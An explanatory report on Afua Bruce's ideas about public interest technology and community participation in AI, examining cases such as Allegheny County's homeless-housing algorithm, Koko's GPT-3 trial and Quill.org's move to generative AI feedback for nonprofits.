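# Afua Bruce on equitable, community-centered and responsible AI

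## Afua Bruce's career and the idea of public interest technology

Afua Bruce is an American engineer and consultant who writes and advises on how organizations should build, buy and fund technology, especially technology that serves people in need. She has worked for IBM, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the White House, a think tank and a data science nonprofit. She sets out her views most fully in *The Tech That Comes Next* (2022), written with Amy Sample Ward, who runs NTEN, a nonprofit that promotes skilled and fair use of technology for social causes. They argue that the people whose lives a system changes, the affected community, should share in decisions about it. Many of these people never use the system themselves. For example, the affected community includes a family that loses its health coverage because a state computer system removed it from a list, as well as the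 clerk who operates the system.

### From IBM to ANB Advisory Group

Bruce earned a degree in computer engineering at Purdue University, worked at IBM during her studies and joined it afterwards as a software engineer. In a 2026 podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Prioritizing Public Interest with Afua Bruce*, she credits IBM with teaching her the discipline of delivering code and how engineers, technical sales staff and release managers have to work together. After an MBA at the University of Michigan, she went to the FBI as a special advisor and then held several posts there in science and technology strategy. She says in All Tech Is Human's *How Afua Bruce is Helping to Co-Create a Better Tech Future* that at the FBI she saw how closely technology, policy and society are connected and decided to work where they meet.

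She next worked at the White House as executive director of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science and technology policy across federal agencies. She then moved to New America, a think tank in Washington, as director of engineering for its new Public Interest Technology program. Under her, the program worked on criminal justice, foster care, immigration and the opioid epidemic, among other subjects, according to the Belfer Center's short biography, *Afua Bruce*. She also helped launch a network of universities that train students for this kind of work, and in Code for America's *Carrying a Legacy, Leading the Field*, a 2021 interview, she counts it among the things she is proudest of.

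In 2020 she became chief program officer of DataKind, which matches volunteer data scientists with nonprofits and social enterprises that aim to meet a social need. Late that year she served on the team that reviewed the Justice Department for the incoming Biden administration.

She now runs her own consulting firm, ANB Advisory Group. According to Michigan Ross' *Afua Bruce*, an alumni profile, the firm supports organizations in every sector that develop, implement or fund technology. Bruce told All Tech Is Human that she helps funders design grant and investment programs, helps nonprofits with strategy, and helps private companies build responsible products. Neither the profile nor the interview names the companies. She knows from the inside how technology companies and foundations make decisions, but she also earns part of her living from the kinds of institution she asks to change in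 her book.

Much of her recent public work concerns AI. She writes *The Impact Algorithm*, a Nonprofit Quarterly column on technology for nonprofit leaders. *Afua Bruce at the Global Nonprofit Leaders Summit* (DeviThomas, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes her 2024 keynote on AI. The book came out some months before ChatGPT made people familiar with generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content from patterns it has learned in data. Bruce has since applied the book's argument to this technology, usually under the heading of responsible AI, by which she means AI that is secure, protects privacy, limits bias and serves the people it affects.

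### What she means by public interest technology

Bruce told Pondering AI that if you ask ten people what public interest technology is, you will get ten to fifteen definitions. She defines it as work where technology, people and policy meet. The work deliberately combines technical and non-technical expertise, and it puts people and justice at the center of what it delivers.

*Public Interest Technology* (Muñoz, Graubard and colleagues, 2018), a New America report that Bruce co-authored, includes an essay by Sara Hudson, a fellow of the program, who collected fourteen definitions of the term from fourteen colleagues. Hudson found that people used it to mean a field, a profession, a method, a solution and an aspiration. She wrote that funders tend to explain it by analogy with public interest law. In the 1970s, the civil rights and anti-poverty movements gave rise to a branch of law in which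 lawyers could serve the public as a full-time paid career, rather than mostly as volunteers on the side. The hope was to create similar careers for engineers and designers.

Hudson's account of the method relies on tools from private industry that save time, money and labor. Bruce does not object to saving labor, but her definition mentions justice rather than efficiency. That brings her closer to Stanford PIT Lab's *What is Public Interest Technology (PIT)?*, which prioritizes the people whom existing systems serve worst and counts those with lived experience of a problem among the field's practitioners.

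Her definition is also wider than Hudson's description of the profession, which centers on government, universities and nonprofits. Bruce points out that anyone who builds a product with many users affects society, whatever the legal form of the company. But if a commercial product can count as public interest technology, people can no longer use the type of organization to decide what the term excludes. Somebody has to judge, case by case, whether a product puts people and justice first, and the book is about who that should be.

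Bruce describes two misconceptions about public interest technology. One is that its problems are easy, so an engineer could work on them as a break from real work. She gives the example of a service that must work reliably for anyone, at any hour, from any place and on any kind of internet connection. Software that tailors lessons to each student is hard for a different reason, because it must keep the student's data secure and respect the student's dignity. Some of the difficulty comes from having to serve everybody. A company can decide not to serve customers with poor connections, but Sample Ward and Bruce say that social impact organizations can't settle for a product that works for only some of their clients.

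The other misconception is that technology alone or policy alone will solve everything, and Bruce has met people who believe each. She likes to cite Catherine Nakalembe, a University of Maryland researcher who uses AI to predict drought in eastern Africa and says she has yet to see a prediction put a water pump in the ground. A fellow in New America's program combined technology and policy by working with Rhode Island's child welfare department to redesign how it brings in new foster parents. Muñoz and colleagues report that the number of eligible families in the state nearly doubled in a single weekend. This is the program's own account, but a technologist without access to the department, or an official with no one to rework the process, would probably have achieved less.

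### Who decides: the argument of the book

*The Tech That Comes Next* starts from the premise that technology reflects the choices of the people who make it. A small, powerful group makes the most widely used products, and in the large technology companies that group is overwhelmingly white and male. Their products fit the lives they know. When a product shuts some people out, companies tend to call this an unintended consequence. Sample Ward and Bruce reply that the same consequences often recur, and that they fall on populations that other institutions had already ignored or underinvested in.

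Bruce calls this arrangement systemic exclusion. The closing chapter, *Where Will You Go Next?*, extends the phrase beyond who writes code to who seems worthy of leading change, receiving funding or making policy. The book proposes to invert the system by making inclusion the norm and giving people at the edge of decisions a central role in them. In *Virtual event*, an account of her talk to the international agricultural research organization CGIAR, Bruce describes the goal as a shift to prioritizing "community, accountability, and shared resources." She also links exclusion to algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors or unequal treatment in a system's outputs that disadvantage some groups. She told the audience that when mostly white men in Silicon Valley develop the technology, the first AI systems often rely on biased data and have inequality built in.

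The published extracts support this argument mainly with cases, which do not all point to the same cause. As evidence that the ranks of technologists have narrowed, the book cites the percentage of women studying computer science, which peaked in the mid-1980s. That figure covers sex but not race or class. The book also retells a case from the scholar Virginia Eubanks, in which a state-run health benefits system began to remove members automatically, often wrongly, and left them to find out why and enroll again. A more diverse team of programmers might well have built the same system if given the same order, because the decisive choice was made by officials who wanted to automate enrollment in the name of efficiency and integrity.

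The case is weak evidence that a homogeneous workforce makes bad products. It is much better evidence that harm follows when the people who commission and pay for a system do not have to answer to the people who live under it. The book's argument depends on this broader claim, since its remedy goes well beyond hiring. Bruce said at the CGIAR event that "it doesn't take an engineer" to decide about technologies that affect your own life.

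### Five roles, and what the book asks of each

The book divides the work among five groups, with a chapter for each. Bruce also asked the groups questions based on this division at an African civic technology event, which Mutua describes in *Book Talk*.

| Role | What Sample Ward and Bruce ask | Bruce's question, as Mutua reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Social impact organizations | Bring all staff into strategic conversations about technology; hand repetitive tasks to software and keep people for work that needs empathy and judgment; share infrastructure with other organizations | How do you support and equip your own staff, as well as your clients? |
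| Technologists | Build on security, privacy and ethical use; explain data and tools plainly; include non-technologists in decisions; admit when the solution is not technical | How are you investing in the affected community's ability to own the system in the long term? |
| Funders and investors | Pay for inclusive development; leave room for attempts that fail; give community members a formal say in decisions that touch them | Will you fund engagement, repeated revision and long-term support? |
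| Policymakers | Open policymaking to more people and bring technical expertise into it | Do you consult the communities that technology has harmed most before you write the rules? |
| Communities | Take an active part in developing, testing and deploying solutions | What do you want to change, and what are your biggest dreams? |

According to Mutua, Bruce wants the answers from communities, in the last row, to determine how the other four groups set their priorities. But those four groups have the money, the engineers and the power to make law, and asking communities a question does not oblige anyone to act on the answer. Sample Ward and Bruce acknowledge that the work is hard and say that the book offers no checklist. Another difficulty is deciding who speaks for a community whose members disagree. Someone at the CGIAR talk raised a similar concern by asking how the approach scales across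 many different communities, but CGIAR published the question without Bruce's reply.

The method behind the table is usually called participatory design, which means designing a system from the start with the people it will affect. Bruce explains it on Pondering AI with an example from her own life. She used to plan the family vacation alone in a spreadsheet, and was occasionally shocked when relatives she had known all their lives did not want to follow it. She says developers do the same when they read up on a population that needs housing or food, then build a tool and release it. She now asks her family for requests before she opens the spreadsheet. The book's example of the method is a food-rescue charity that uses feedback from staff and the community to decide the order in which it adds features to its platform.

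In their book, Sample Ward and Bruce write that "design with, not for" has been a mantra of civic technology for years but is insufficient by itself. A community may help design a system and still have no control over it once the designers leave. To keep their power, communities need long-term ownership, including the ability to modify the system, expand it or turn it off.

### The trouble with "tech for good"

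Bruce uses the phrase "tech for good" as shorthand for technology with an explicitly positive social purpose, and expects to keep using it. But she objects when people infer from it that an organization with a good mission must also have good technology. She told Pondering AI that an organization may counsel people in distress, feed the hungry or find homes for families without its software necessarily following the principles of secure by design and privacy by design. These principles call on developers to build protection against intruders and limits on the use of personal data into a product from the start.

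Whether an organization's database leaks, or whether a blind client can get through its intake form, depends on how somebody built them, not on the organization's mission. Sample Ward and Bruce name several ways a system can do harm in the service of a good cause: it may be extractive, fail to acknowledge who people are, or be inaccessible. One of their examples is video conferencing software without closed captions. A charity that holds its meetings on such software makes it hard for Deaf people to take part, even if it wants them there.

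A charity has more reason than most organizations to check the technology it uses. Sample Ward and Bruce describe a sector that has given technology low priority for decades, partly because donors want their money to reach clients and tend to regard software as overhead. Tight budgets push organizations toward ready-made products that don't fully suit their clients. Unlike shoppers who dislike a website, those clients often cannot go elsewhere. Someone who needs a bed tonight will fill in whatever form the shelter uses and hand over whatever data it asks for.

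## How bias enters AI systems and how affected communities can shape them

Because people in need often can't go elsewhere, Bruce wants them to have a say before anyone builds or buys the software they will depend on. She applied this to AI in a 2023 Guardian article, which the University of the Witwatersrand lists as *Living with Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In her approach, communities first name their needs and dreams. Developers treat these as constraints on what they build, and then people decide whether to use AI at all.

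Bruce asked ChatGPT which country has the best jollof rice, a dish that West Africans like to argue about, to show that AI, too, follows its makers' choices. ChatGPT replied that the question was subjective and that a language model has no personal opinions. If a company can make a chatbot avoid taking sides on this question, it can also build in limits that a community asks for.

### Where the bias comes from

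If the text that a language model learns from contains little by or about a group, the model has few examples and makes more mistakes about that group. For example, Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers but far less writing online than English, so a model has much less Yoruba text to learn from. If the text often repeats a stereotype, the model also learns the stereotype.

*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) put the same exam questions to 36 language models in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24 percentage points between widely written languages and those with little text. Some of the difference may come from translation, and newer models may have narrowed it. Still, a nonprofit that tests a chatbot only in English won't find out how well it serves clients who write in other languages.

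Bruce's own example of bias is an image search, and it has a different cause. On April 5, 2016 an MBA student tweeted the results of two Google searches, one for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" and one for professional ones. The first mostly showed Black women with natural hair and the second white women. ATTN:'s *These Are the Ridiculous Results You Get When You Google 'Unprofessional' Hairstyles* (2016) names her as Bonnie Kamona. She made the results famous but was not the first to notice them: her tweet, which EURweb reproduces, begins by crediting another tweet that suggested the search. A reporter got similar results for The Daily Dot's *What's with these racist Google Image searches for 'professional hair'?*

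Google Images relied mainly on the words around a picture to identify its content. Many of the pictures in its "unprofessional hair" results came from blogs and articles in which people of color protested against prejudice about their hair, according to South China Morning Post's *Do Google's 'unprofessional hair' results show it is racist?*, a reprint of a Guardian report. The search engine matched the word "unprofessional" without accounting for the argument around it.

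Four years later, Google did not seem to have fixed much, according to Marie (2020) in *Google Explains Photos Of Black People Listed Under "Unprofessional Hairstyles"*. Cathy Edwards, the vice president in charge of Google Images, gave the same explanation about matching words and admitted that the association could be painful to see. She said Google was working to improve but named no specific change. Truth or Fiction, which dates her statement to June 10, 2020, adds that some of the images, but not all, came from articles condemning the prejudice.

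The case supports Bruce's claim that a system can produce biased results without anyone intending it. But more representative data would not have been enough to fix the results, because Black writers had supplied many of the pages. Those writers were probably the people best placed to catch the error, if Google had asked them to try the product.

### Asking first: Rescuing Leftover Cuisine

Rescuing Leftover Cuisine, the food-rescue charity from the book, is Bruce's fullest example of designing with people instead of for them. It began in New York with people who carried a restaurant's surplus food on foot or by bike to neighbors who needed it. When the charity wanted to expand, it worked with a consulting company to build a platform. Bruce told Pondering AI that volunteers, community members and restaurant owners could all file requests, follow them through the process, see whether they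 made it into the product and read an explanation.

The tracking is important because everyone can see which suggestions the developer refuses and can dispute the stated reasons. Without a public list, a developer could collect suggestions and quietly ignore them all. By 2022 the charity was working in eight US cities, and Sample Ward and Bruce credit the platform with freeing its staff to plan the expansion.

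Neither account gives the number of requests from people who receive the food, or how many of those succeeded. Restaurants that want faster pickups and families that want more choice may be competing for the same development budget, and someone still has to decide between them. Unlike most users of AI, the charity also owned its platform, so its developers could change whatever people complained about.

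### The comic-strip study

A system that somebody else has already built is harder to influence. Bruce cites a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh used comic strips to discuss a homeless-services algorithm. She presents it as consultation before deployment, but the algorithm had already been in use for over two years, according to *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023). The paper gives the algorithm a pseudonym, but the county documents it cites describe the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which ranks homeless people in the Pittsburgh area for long-term housing.

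The county has far too little of this housing. In 2019, about 800 places became free, while more than 2,000 eligible households were assessed, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). To rank an applicant, a county worker presses a button and the software pulls that person's records from county databases. The version the researchers studied predicted three outcomes over the next year if the person stayed homeless: four or more emergency room visits, a mental health hospital stay and a jail booking. It turned the predictions into a score from 1 to 10, and people with higher scores got priority.

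Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people: four county workers, five workers at nonprofit service providers and twelve people who were or had been homeless. Each received $60 for a one-to-one session that lasted 108 minutes on average. The researchers drew eight comic strips, each about one part of the system's design, such as what it should predict or which data it should use. Each strip introduced a decision and left a panel blank for the participant's own idea. The participant then heard what other people had suggested before seeing the last panel, which showed what the county had done. The drawings helped people who had trouble reading, and the private sessions let homeless participants disagree with county workers without facing them.

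People with no background in AI found specific faults in the design. One county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week and then stops because he has moved into a tent. His health is probably worse, but his records now show less need. A service provider suspected that the three predictions measured costs to hospitals and jails more than harm to the person. Others worried about people who leave few records because they avoid public services after bad experiences there.

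The participants wanted different things. One service provider asked how a system could be fair if it ignored race, while a Black participant who was homeless at the time thought race should not count. Some objected to ranking people for housing at all. Several wanted the county to use its data differently, for instance to connect people to all the services they might need or to spare them from repeating their story to every new official. These last answers support Bruce's order of questions, since a developer who asks only about the score will not hear them.

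The sample can't show how common each opinion was. The researchers also found their homeless participants through county workers and service providers, so they probably missed people who avoid both. These limits matter less for spotting faults, because it takes only one person to point out that a drop in hospital visits can be a bad sign.

### Did the system change?

The county did revise the algorithm, though perhaps not because of the study. It began work in the fall of 2024 and dates the new version to August 2025. In its *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that it wanted to improve performance and that supportive housing is known to prevent future homelessness, but it does not mention the comic strips. Kuo and colleagues report that some service providers contacted the county after their sessions, so those providers may have had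 some influence.

The biggest change is that a fourth prediction, the risk of further homelessness, now makes up half the score. For five years, the county had given out housing with a score that barely predicted this risk. Given one person who would be homeless again within the year and one who wouldn't, the old score ranked the first higher only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The new score does so 68 percent of the time. Here is how the revision compares with what participants asked for.

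| What participants wanted | What the county reported in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| More recent data | The training data, which used to end in September 2019, now runs to June 2024 |
| Predictions about harm to the person, not costs to public services | The three original predictions remain but now make up half the score |
| Attention to people who avoid services | The new prediction counts only shelter stays and contact with street outreach, so it can still miss them |
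| Success judged by results such as stable housing | The county judges the model by how well it predicts |
| Freedom for workers to overrule the score | Staff can always discuss a case, according to the county; workers told the researchers that the county discouraged overrides |
| Regular feedback sessions after launch | The county's list of meetings ends in May 2020, three months before launch |

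The revision also changed who gets housing. Among single people with the top score, the share of women fell from 30 to 23 percent. The county explains that men are more likely to be homeless again within a year (38 percent, compared with 26 percent of women) and concludes that the update does not substantially shift who gets help. But a service provider in the study had complained that a young woman newly alone on the street would score close to zero, even though she was in more danger than someone who had been there for years. Bruce would consult the people waiting for housing on whether the risk of staying homeless should count for more than the danger of being homeless, because statistics can't settle that kind of choice.

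Even a well-informed applicant would struggle to check what the system does. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services tells the public that the model does not use race, but its technical report from the same month lists race among the personal characteristics considered as inputs.

Consultation does not replace technical skill either. The old scores helped decide who got housing, and because housing protects people, many of the highest-risk people went on to do fairly well. A model trained on their records might underestimate the risk to similar people. The county's analysts therefore trained the new version only on people who had not received housing, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people who had. Showing people a comic strip is unlikely to reveal this problem, which is why Bruce's definition of public interest technology calls for both community and technical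 expertise.

### Deciding whether to use AI at all

Participants who objected to ranking people could not act on their objection. The county does not let applicants opt out of the score if it has enough data to produce one. Bruce's last step is to give affected people a real chance to reject a system. Her example is Koko, an online service where people in distress get messages of support from other users. She cites its trial of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, as proof that users did not want AI counseling.

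Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, gives a different account. In October 2022 Koko let users who were writing to someone in distress ask GPT-3 for a draft, which they could edit, send or reject. The test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. In a Twitter thread about the results, copied on Upcarta, Morris said that users rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones and that response times fell by half. He added, "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

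Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users and that the users were upset when they found out. Morris told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He said users had known because Koko explained the feature when they joined and labeled each message as written with a bot. He ended the test after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile." No ethics board had reviewed the test, and John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, warned that people who seek this kind of help are vulnerable and that a service should tell them more than it has to.

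If Morris is right, the users liked the messages and the people in charge did not, which is nearly the opposite of Bruce's point. But the only evidence is his word, and *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reports that he told NBC News he had no official data to share. The trial shows a company deciding for its users twice, when it started the test and when it stopped, but it doesn't prove that users wanted AI help.

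There is better evidence that people care whether a human or an AI is replying to them. Nautilus describes an experiment in which a researcher named Perry and her colleagues asked 1,000 people to share a recent emotional experience. Half expected a reply from a human and half from ChatGPT, but AI wrote all the replies. People felt better about the same kind of message when they believed a human had sent it.

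That was a single exchange, however, and chatbots built for therapy have since done well in randomized trials with people who knew they were talking to a machine. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot in 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Those assigned to use it for four weeks improved more than those assigned to a waiting list. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) compared a chatbot with human therapists in 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Both groups improved, but the women who saw a therapist improved more.

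A chatbot can be better than nothing and still worse than a therapist. People who face a year's wait for a therapist may want the chatbot, even if those who can see one next week may reasonably turn it down. This is a reason to ask people, as Bruce recommends, rather than assume from Koko that they don't want it.

### The limits of participation

Consulting people can also be a way to avoid giving them power. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) warns of this "participation-washing." A company may hold a workshop, take what is useful and advertise the result as inclusive, although the participants had no power to stop or redirect the project. People also do a great deal of unpaid work for AI, such as labeling images to prove they are human, but this work gives them no say in the product. The paper favors long-term relationships in which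 participants share control.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025). They found that companies consulted people mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers or complying with rules, and that this did little to shift power toward those affected.

Timing can have the same effect, as it did in Allegheny County. The county's research partners began work on the model in 2017, and the county presented the project to outside experts in October 2018. The first of five listed focus groups with homeless people was in January 2020, seven months before launch, and all five took place within about five weeks. By then the county had already settled on a predictive score, though people could still affect the details. Frontline staff, for instance, had 39 questions removed from a backup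 questionnaire for applicants with too few records. Kuo and colleagues warn that their own method faces the same problem, because an organization that has already spent heavily on a system may accept only small changes.

General-purpose models make the problem worse. A handful of companies train them for hundreds of millions of people and thousands of uses, so it isn't clear who the affected community is, and a shelter in Pittsburgh cannot ask for a different GPT. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) suggests a middle layer between the model and the finished product, where people in one field, such as health care or journalism, would build shared data, tests and rules that many products could use.

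Much of what Bruce proposes applies at that level or below. An organization that can't retrain a model can still choose whether to use it at all, what to use it for, which data to add and when a person must take over. Quill.org, an education nonprofit she has worked with, draws on teachers for its training data. But these choices don't change what the underlying model learned, so a shelter may have to do without the model if it handles the clients' language badly.

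Involving affected communities costs less than it might seem, at least for a single local system. Kuo and colleagues paid their participants $1,260 in total. The larger expense was the researchers' time analyzing 38 hours of recordings, and a small nonprofit would need help with that work.

Token participation is harder to solve because nothing in Bruce's method forces an organization to listen. Short of a legal duty, her best answer is the public list of requests at Rescuing Leftover Cuisine, which at least shows people what happened to their ideas. Allegheny County already publishes something similar but much smaller, a table with its responses to two concerns from before the launch, about missing and inaccurate records. The county could add the objections from the comic-strip sessions and say which it accepted or rejected and why.

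## How nonprofits should choose, pay for and evaluate AI

Even when an affected community wants an AI system, a nonprofit still has to choose a product, find the money and check that it works. Bruce warns nonprofits about two opposite errors and told Pondering AI a story about each. Years ago she volunteered for a group that taught literacy in homeless and domestic violence shelters. At nine one night she watched a fellow volunteer add up a line in Excel by clicking one cell after another. She offered to finish in a minute what had already taken him fifteen. He told her the work was "a labor of love" and that they should accept it.

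Donors make the other error. Over the past year, well-meaning people have called Bruce to offer a lot of money for AI to "solve the nonprofit sector." She asks them what type of AI they have in mind and whom they have talked to.

Bruce doesn't object to productivity gains, as long as the time saved leads to better services for more people. The volunteer needed a spreadsheet formula, not AI, and some of the projects Bruce praises are almost as simple. She says many organizations have made a significant difference by updating the software they use to track their contacts, or by rebuilding the platforms that connect volunteers with community members. A charity that begins by asking how to use AI may overlook fixes like these. According to DeviThomas's summary of her 2024 keynote, Bruce suggested identifying pain points as one way to get started.

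### Six steps for one purchase

In a 2025 column for Nonprofit Quarterly, Bruce set out six steps for managing a change in technology. They apply to any software, and a hypothetical AI purchase can illustrate them. A housing charity wants its 25 caseworkers to use a tool that listens to their meetings with clients and drafts the case notes. The example is realistic, since a foundation in the Washington area has paid for two organizations to try AI documentation software in supportive housing (Wong, Brine and colleagues, *Choosing Your AI Path*, 2026).

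1. Define a clear, real need, and reconsider the project if you can't. The charity finds out how long caseworkers spend on notes and why. If most of that time goes on copying the same facts into two county forms, a tool that drafts notes won't help much.
2. Form a team that reflects the whole organization. It should include a new caseworker and the person who runs the client database as well as the director. Some San Francisco nonprofits have set up AI task forces that range from frontline staff to leadership, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Reflections on AI Implementation and Guardrails for Community-Based Organizations*.
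3. Write the plan together. One person can own it, but staff help to set the goals. Caseworkers may hope for more time with each client while the director hopes for more clients per caseworker, and they should settle this before anyone signs a contract.
4. Build on early wins, and be honest about problems. Three caseworkers try the tool for a month. If it saves them time but mixes up names, the charity tells everyone both facts. Bruce warns that staff who have been misled once will be harder to persuade next time.
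5. Use bureaucracy for good. The charity writes down who checks the drafts, who deletes the recordings and who renews the contract, so that the system does not depend on one enthusiast.
6. Communicate throughout. Staff hear regularly how the project is going and how much support it has.

The fifth step addresses a common weakness. According to The NonProfit Times' *Nonprofits Embrace AI, But Little To Show For It So Far*, 81 percent of the 346 nonprofits surveyed for a 2026 report used AI without documenting how, so employees who left took that knowledge with them. Virtuous, which sells fundraising software, and the collaborative Fundraising.AI conducted the survey.

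The six steps cover only people inside the organization and don't mention the clients whose conversations the tool records, though Bruce writes afterwards that the process honors "community wisdom and expertise." A charity could follow all six and install the tool without asking any clients. To also meet the standard of her book, it would have to put clients on the team and ask them about recording while it can still drop the idea.

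To show that nonprofits are not alone in struggling with technology, Bruce cites a 2020 study by McKinsey and Oxford University that she says found 17 percent of large IT projects fail badly enough to threaten the company's existence. The figure is at least eight years older than that and comes from McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value*, which was in circulation by October 2012 and draws on more than 5,400 projects. The researchers counted a project as large if its initial price was above $15 million, and as disastrous if it ran more than 200 percent over budget. The 17 percent therefore measures budget overruns, not how many companies nearly collapsed.

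Few charities will ever start a project of that size. Community Rebuilders, a Michigan housing nonprofit that Wong and colleagues describe, has an annual budget of about $5 million. The same research also found that each additional year spent on a project increased the cost overrun by 15 percent, which is less dramatic but more useful to an organization like this. The rate may differ for small projects, but the finding is a reason to prefer short trials like the one in step four.

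### The price of free software

Bruce describes a trap that she and Sample Ward also wrote about in their book. A nonprofit accepts free or discounted products from three companies in turn. Setup is cheap because the companies waive or reduce the fee, but maintenance costs rise later. If the products don't work together, the nonprofit has to pay for more software to connect them. Somebody also has to update and secure all three.

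Suppose a company gives the housing charity its note-taking tool free for the first year. All the amounts below are invented.

| Invented cost | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | $0 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Connection to the client database | $5,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Security checks and updates | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Staff training | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $8,000 | $9,500 | $12,500 |

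The free tool costs $30,000 over three years. A competing product that charges $4,000 a year and already works with the database would cost $19,000, including the same spending on security and training. By the second year, however, the charity has its notes in the free tool and its staff know how to use it, so switching would cost money too.

Before accepting a gift, a charity can ask what the renewal price will be, which of its systems the product works with and how it can get its data back. Bruce doesn't tell charities to refuse gifts, and she doesn't know of any that would turn down money.

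Such costs count as overhead, the money spent running the organization rather than directly on its programs, and many charities try to keep it low, sometimes at around 10 percent of spending. Bruce says it is an "extreme misunderstanding of how budgets work" to think that money spent on technology or salaries does not go to people. In her view, an organization that cares about its clients has to protect their data and give them a service that is easy to use.

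She also says that any private company spends a larger share of its budget than that on technology. This is doubtful as a general rule, since a supermarket chain, for example, spends most of its money on stock and staff, but her case doesn't depend on the claim. Donors can't learn from a low overhead figure whether anyone found a home, and a charity can reach its target by neglecting security and leaving its clients' files open to theft. Donors like the figure partly because it is easy to check, so charities that want to abandon it will need to offer other evidence of good work.

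In a 2026 survey by NTEN and the consulting nonprofit Bridgespan, 69 percent of respondents reported no AI-related funding, according to Wong and colleagues. But more respondents named a lack of staff time or capacity to learn as a major barrier (34 percent) than named cost (27 percent). A donated license reduces the cost but takes up more staff time.

Bruce would invest in teams, infrastructure and narrative. Teams include contractors and community members as well as employees. She notes that technology is often half of one person's job at a nonprofit, and she wants technical and program staff to plan together. Infrastructure means shared systems that many organizations can adapt to their own missions. On narrative, she wants nonprofits to talk publicly about their work with technology, because stories about generative AI mostly reflect the goals of for-profit companies.

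Narrative is the hardest of these to justify when money is short, and it may tempt organizations to announce a success before they have measured it. Bruce also advises sharing failed attempts, at least in small groups, which would make the stories more useful to other charities.

### Quill.org's move to generative AI

Bruce's main example of a nonprofit that invested properly is Quill.org, which offers free writing exercises with instant feedback and by 2024 served about three million students a year. Quill had built a separate AI model for each writing prompt. Staff collected thousands of student responses to a prompt, sorted the evidence students used into strong and weak, and trained the model to recognize the difference. In 2024 Quill planned to throw out about 300 of these models and rebuild everything with generative AI, a change its founder, Peter Gault, explained in the Siegel Family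 Endowment's *How Quill.org is Working with Educators to Leverage AI*.

The new system relies on large language models and a great deal of written guidance from teachers. For each prompt, Quill collects 40 to 100 sample student responses and pairs them with feedback written by educators. Every time a student answers, the model receives 5,000 to 8,000 words of directions and examples along with the answer, according to Quill's *Ethical AI for All Learners*. Gault says without this kind of customization, AI models tend to give the answer away. Chen Kulesa, Mission and Croft (2026) add in *Built for Learning* that seven more AI agents constrain the output, for example by checking that the feedback coaches the student or flagging signs of frustration.

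Quill used examples from teachers to steer and adjust language models that had already learned from internet text. Bruce made the project sound bigger than it was when she told Pondering AI that Quill's training data comes from real teachers as opposed to "the internet as a whole," and spoke of developing a product from scratch. Quill's approach is good news for other nonprofits, because writing a hundred good examples costs far less than training a language model.

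For each task, Quill also keeps at least 300 graded responses separate from the examples and uses them to compare versions of the system. More than 600 teachers sit on its advisory council, over two-thirds of them from schools with many low-income students. Every activity goes through three rounds of testing with the council. Quill pays the members for their time, which avoids the unpaid labor that critics of participatory design object to. Ten full-time staff, most of them former teachers, check over 100,000 student responses a year.

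Neither Gault nor Bruce says what the switch cost. Gault said in 2024 that it required "enormous resources," yet Gault (2025), in *For Fair Writing Feedback, AI Needs a Teacher's Touch*, writes that making AI feedback fairer doesn't take "massive budgets." Perhaps the cost seems modest to an organization with large grants. Google gave $1.3 million toward Reading for Evidence, the tool in which students write about a text and get AI feedback, and a small charity could not afford ten full-time reviewers. The investment does seem to save time later. Quill said in a press release carried by K-12 Dive (2025) that its curriculum writers could now produce, test and refine new material in weeks instead of months.

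Bruce says the new product has "great success metrics," but most of the published studies are not about that product. In a randomized trial for the College Board in 2023, before the switch, 82 high school students spent four weeks practicing either sentence combining with Quill or unrelated grammar exercises. The Quill group did much better at revising paragraphs and kept most of that advantage two months later, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation's *Effects of a Quill.org Intervention on Paragraph Revision*.

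The Quill group's score in this trial rose 71 percent, from about 15 to 26, as Quill's *Research & Efficacy* page shows. The other group stayed at about 19. The benefit is still large, but Chen Kulesa and colleagues wrongly describe the 71 percent as an improvement relative to peers.

Leanlab Education's *Writing Gains at Scale* is a much bigger study with a weaker design. It covered 100,200 students in the 2023–24 school year. Those who did at least one recommended practice activity gained 18.3 percentage points on a test of sentence skills, compared with 11.5 points for those who did none. Students who do their exercises may also be more motivated or have more attentive teachers, so the study doesn't show that Quill caused the whole difference. The activities were sentence-level grammar practice, not Reading for Evidence.

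Chen Kulesa and colleagues cite a Mathematica study of Reading for Evidence, which found that students got better at revising sentences and wrote better essays. They don't mention whether the study tested the old AI or the new one. The evidence therefore supports Quill's exercises better than the move to generative AI. To judge the move, researchers would have to compare students who got feedback from the old models with students who got it from the new ones.

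### Measuring what happens to people

Bruce wants organizations to judge technology by what happens to the people they serve. A mental health charity may track how quickly it answers emails, but she would also ask how many people got help and how many felt better afterwards. She again uses the example of Nakalembe's drought predictions. A prediction helps a farmer only if somebody receives it in time, decides what to do and pays for a water pump that works. Bruce says that people who perfect the algorithm and ignore these other steps have solved "maybe half the problem."

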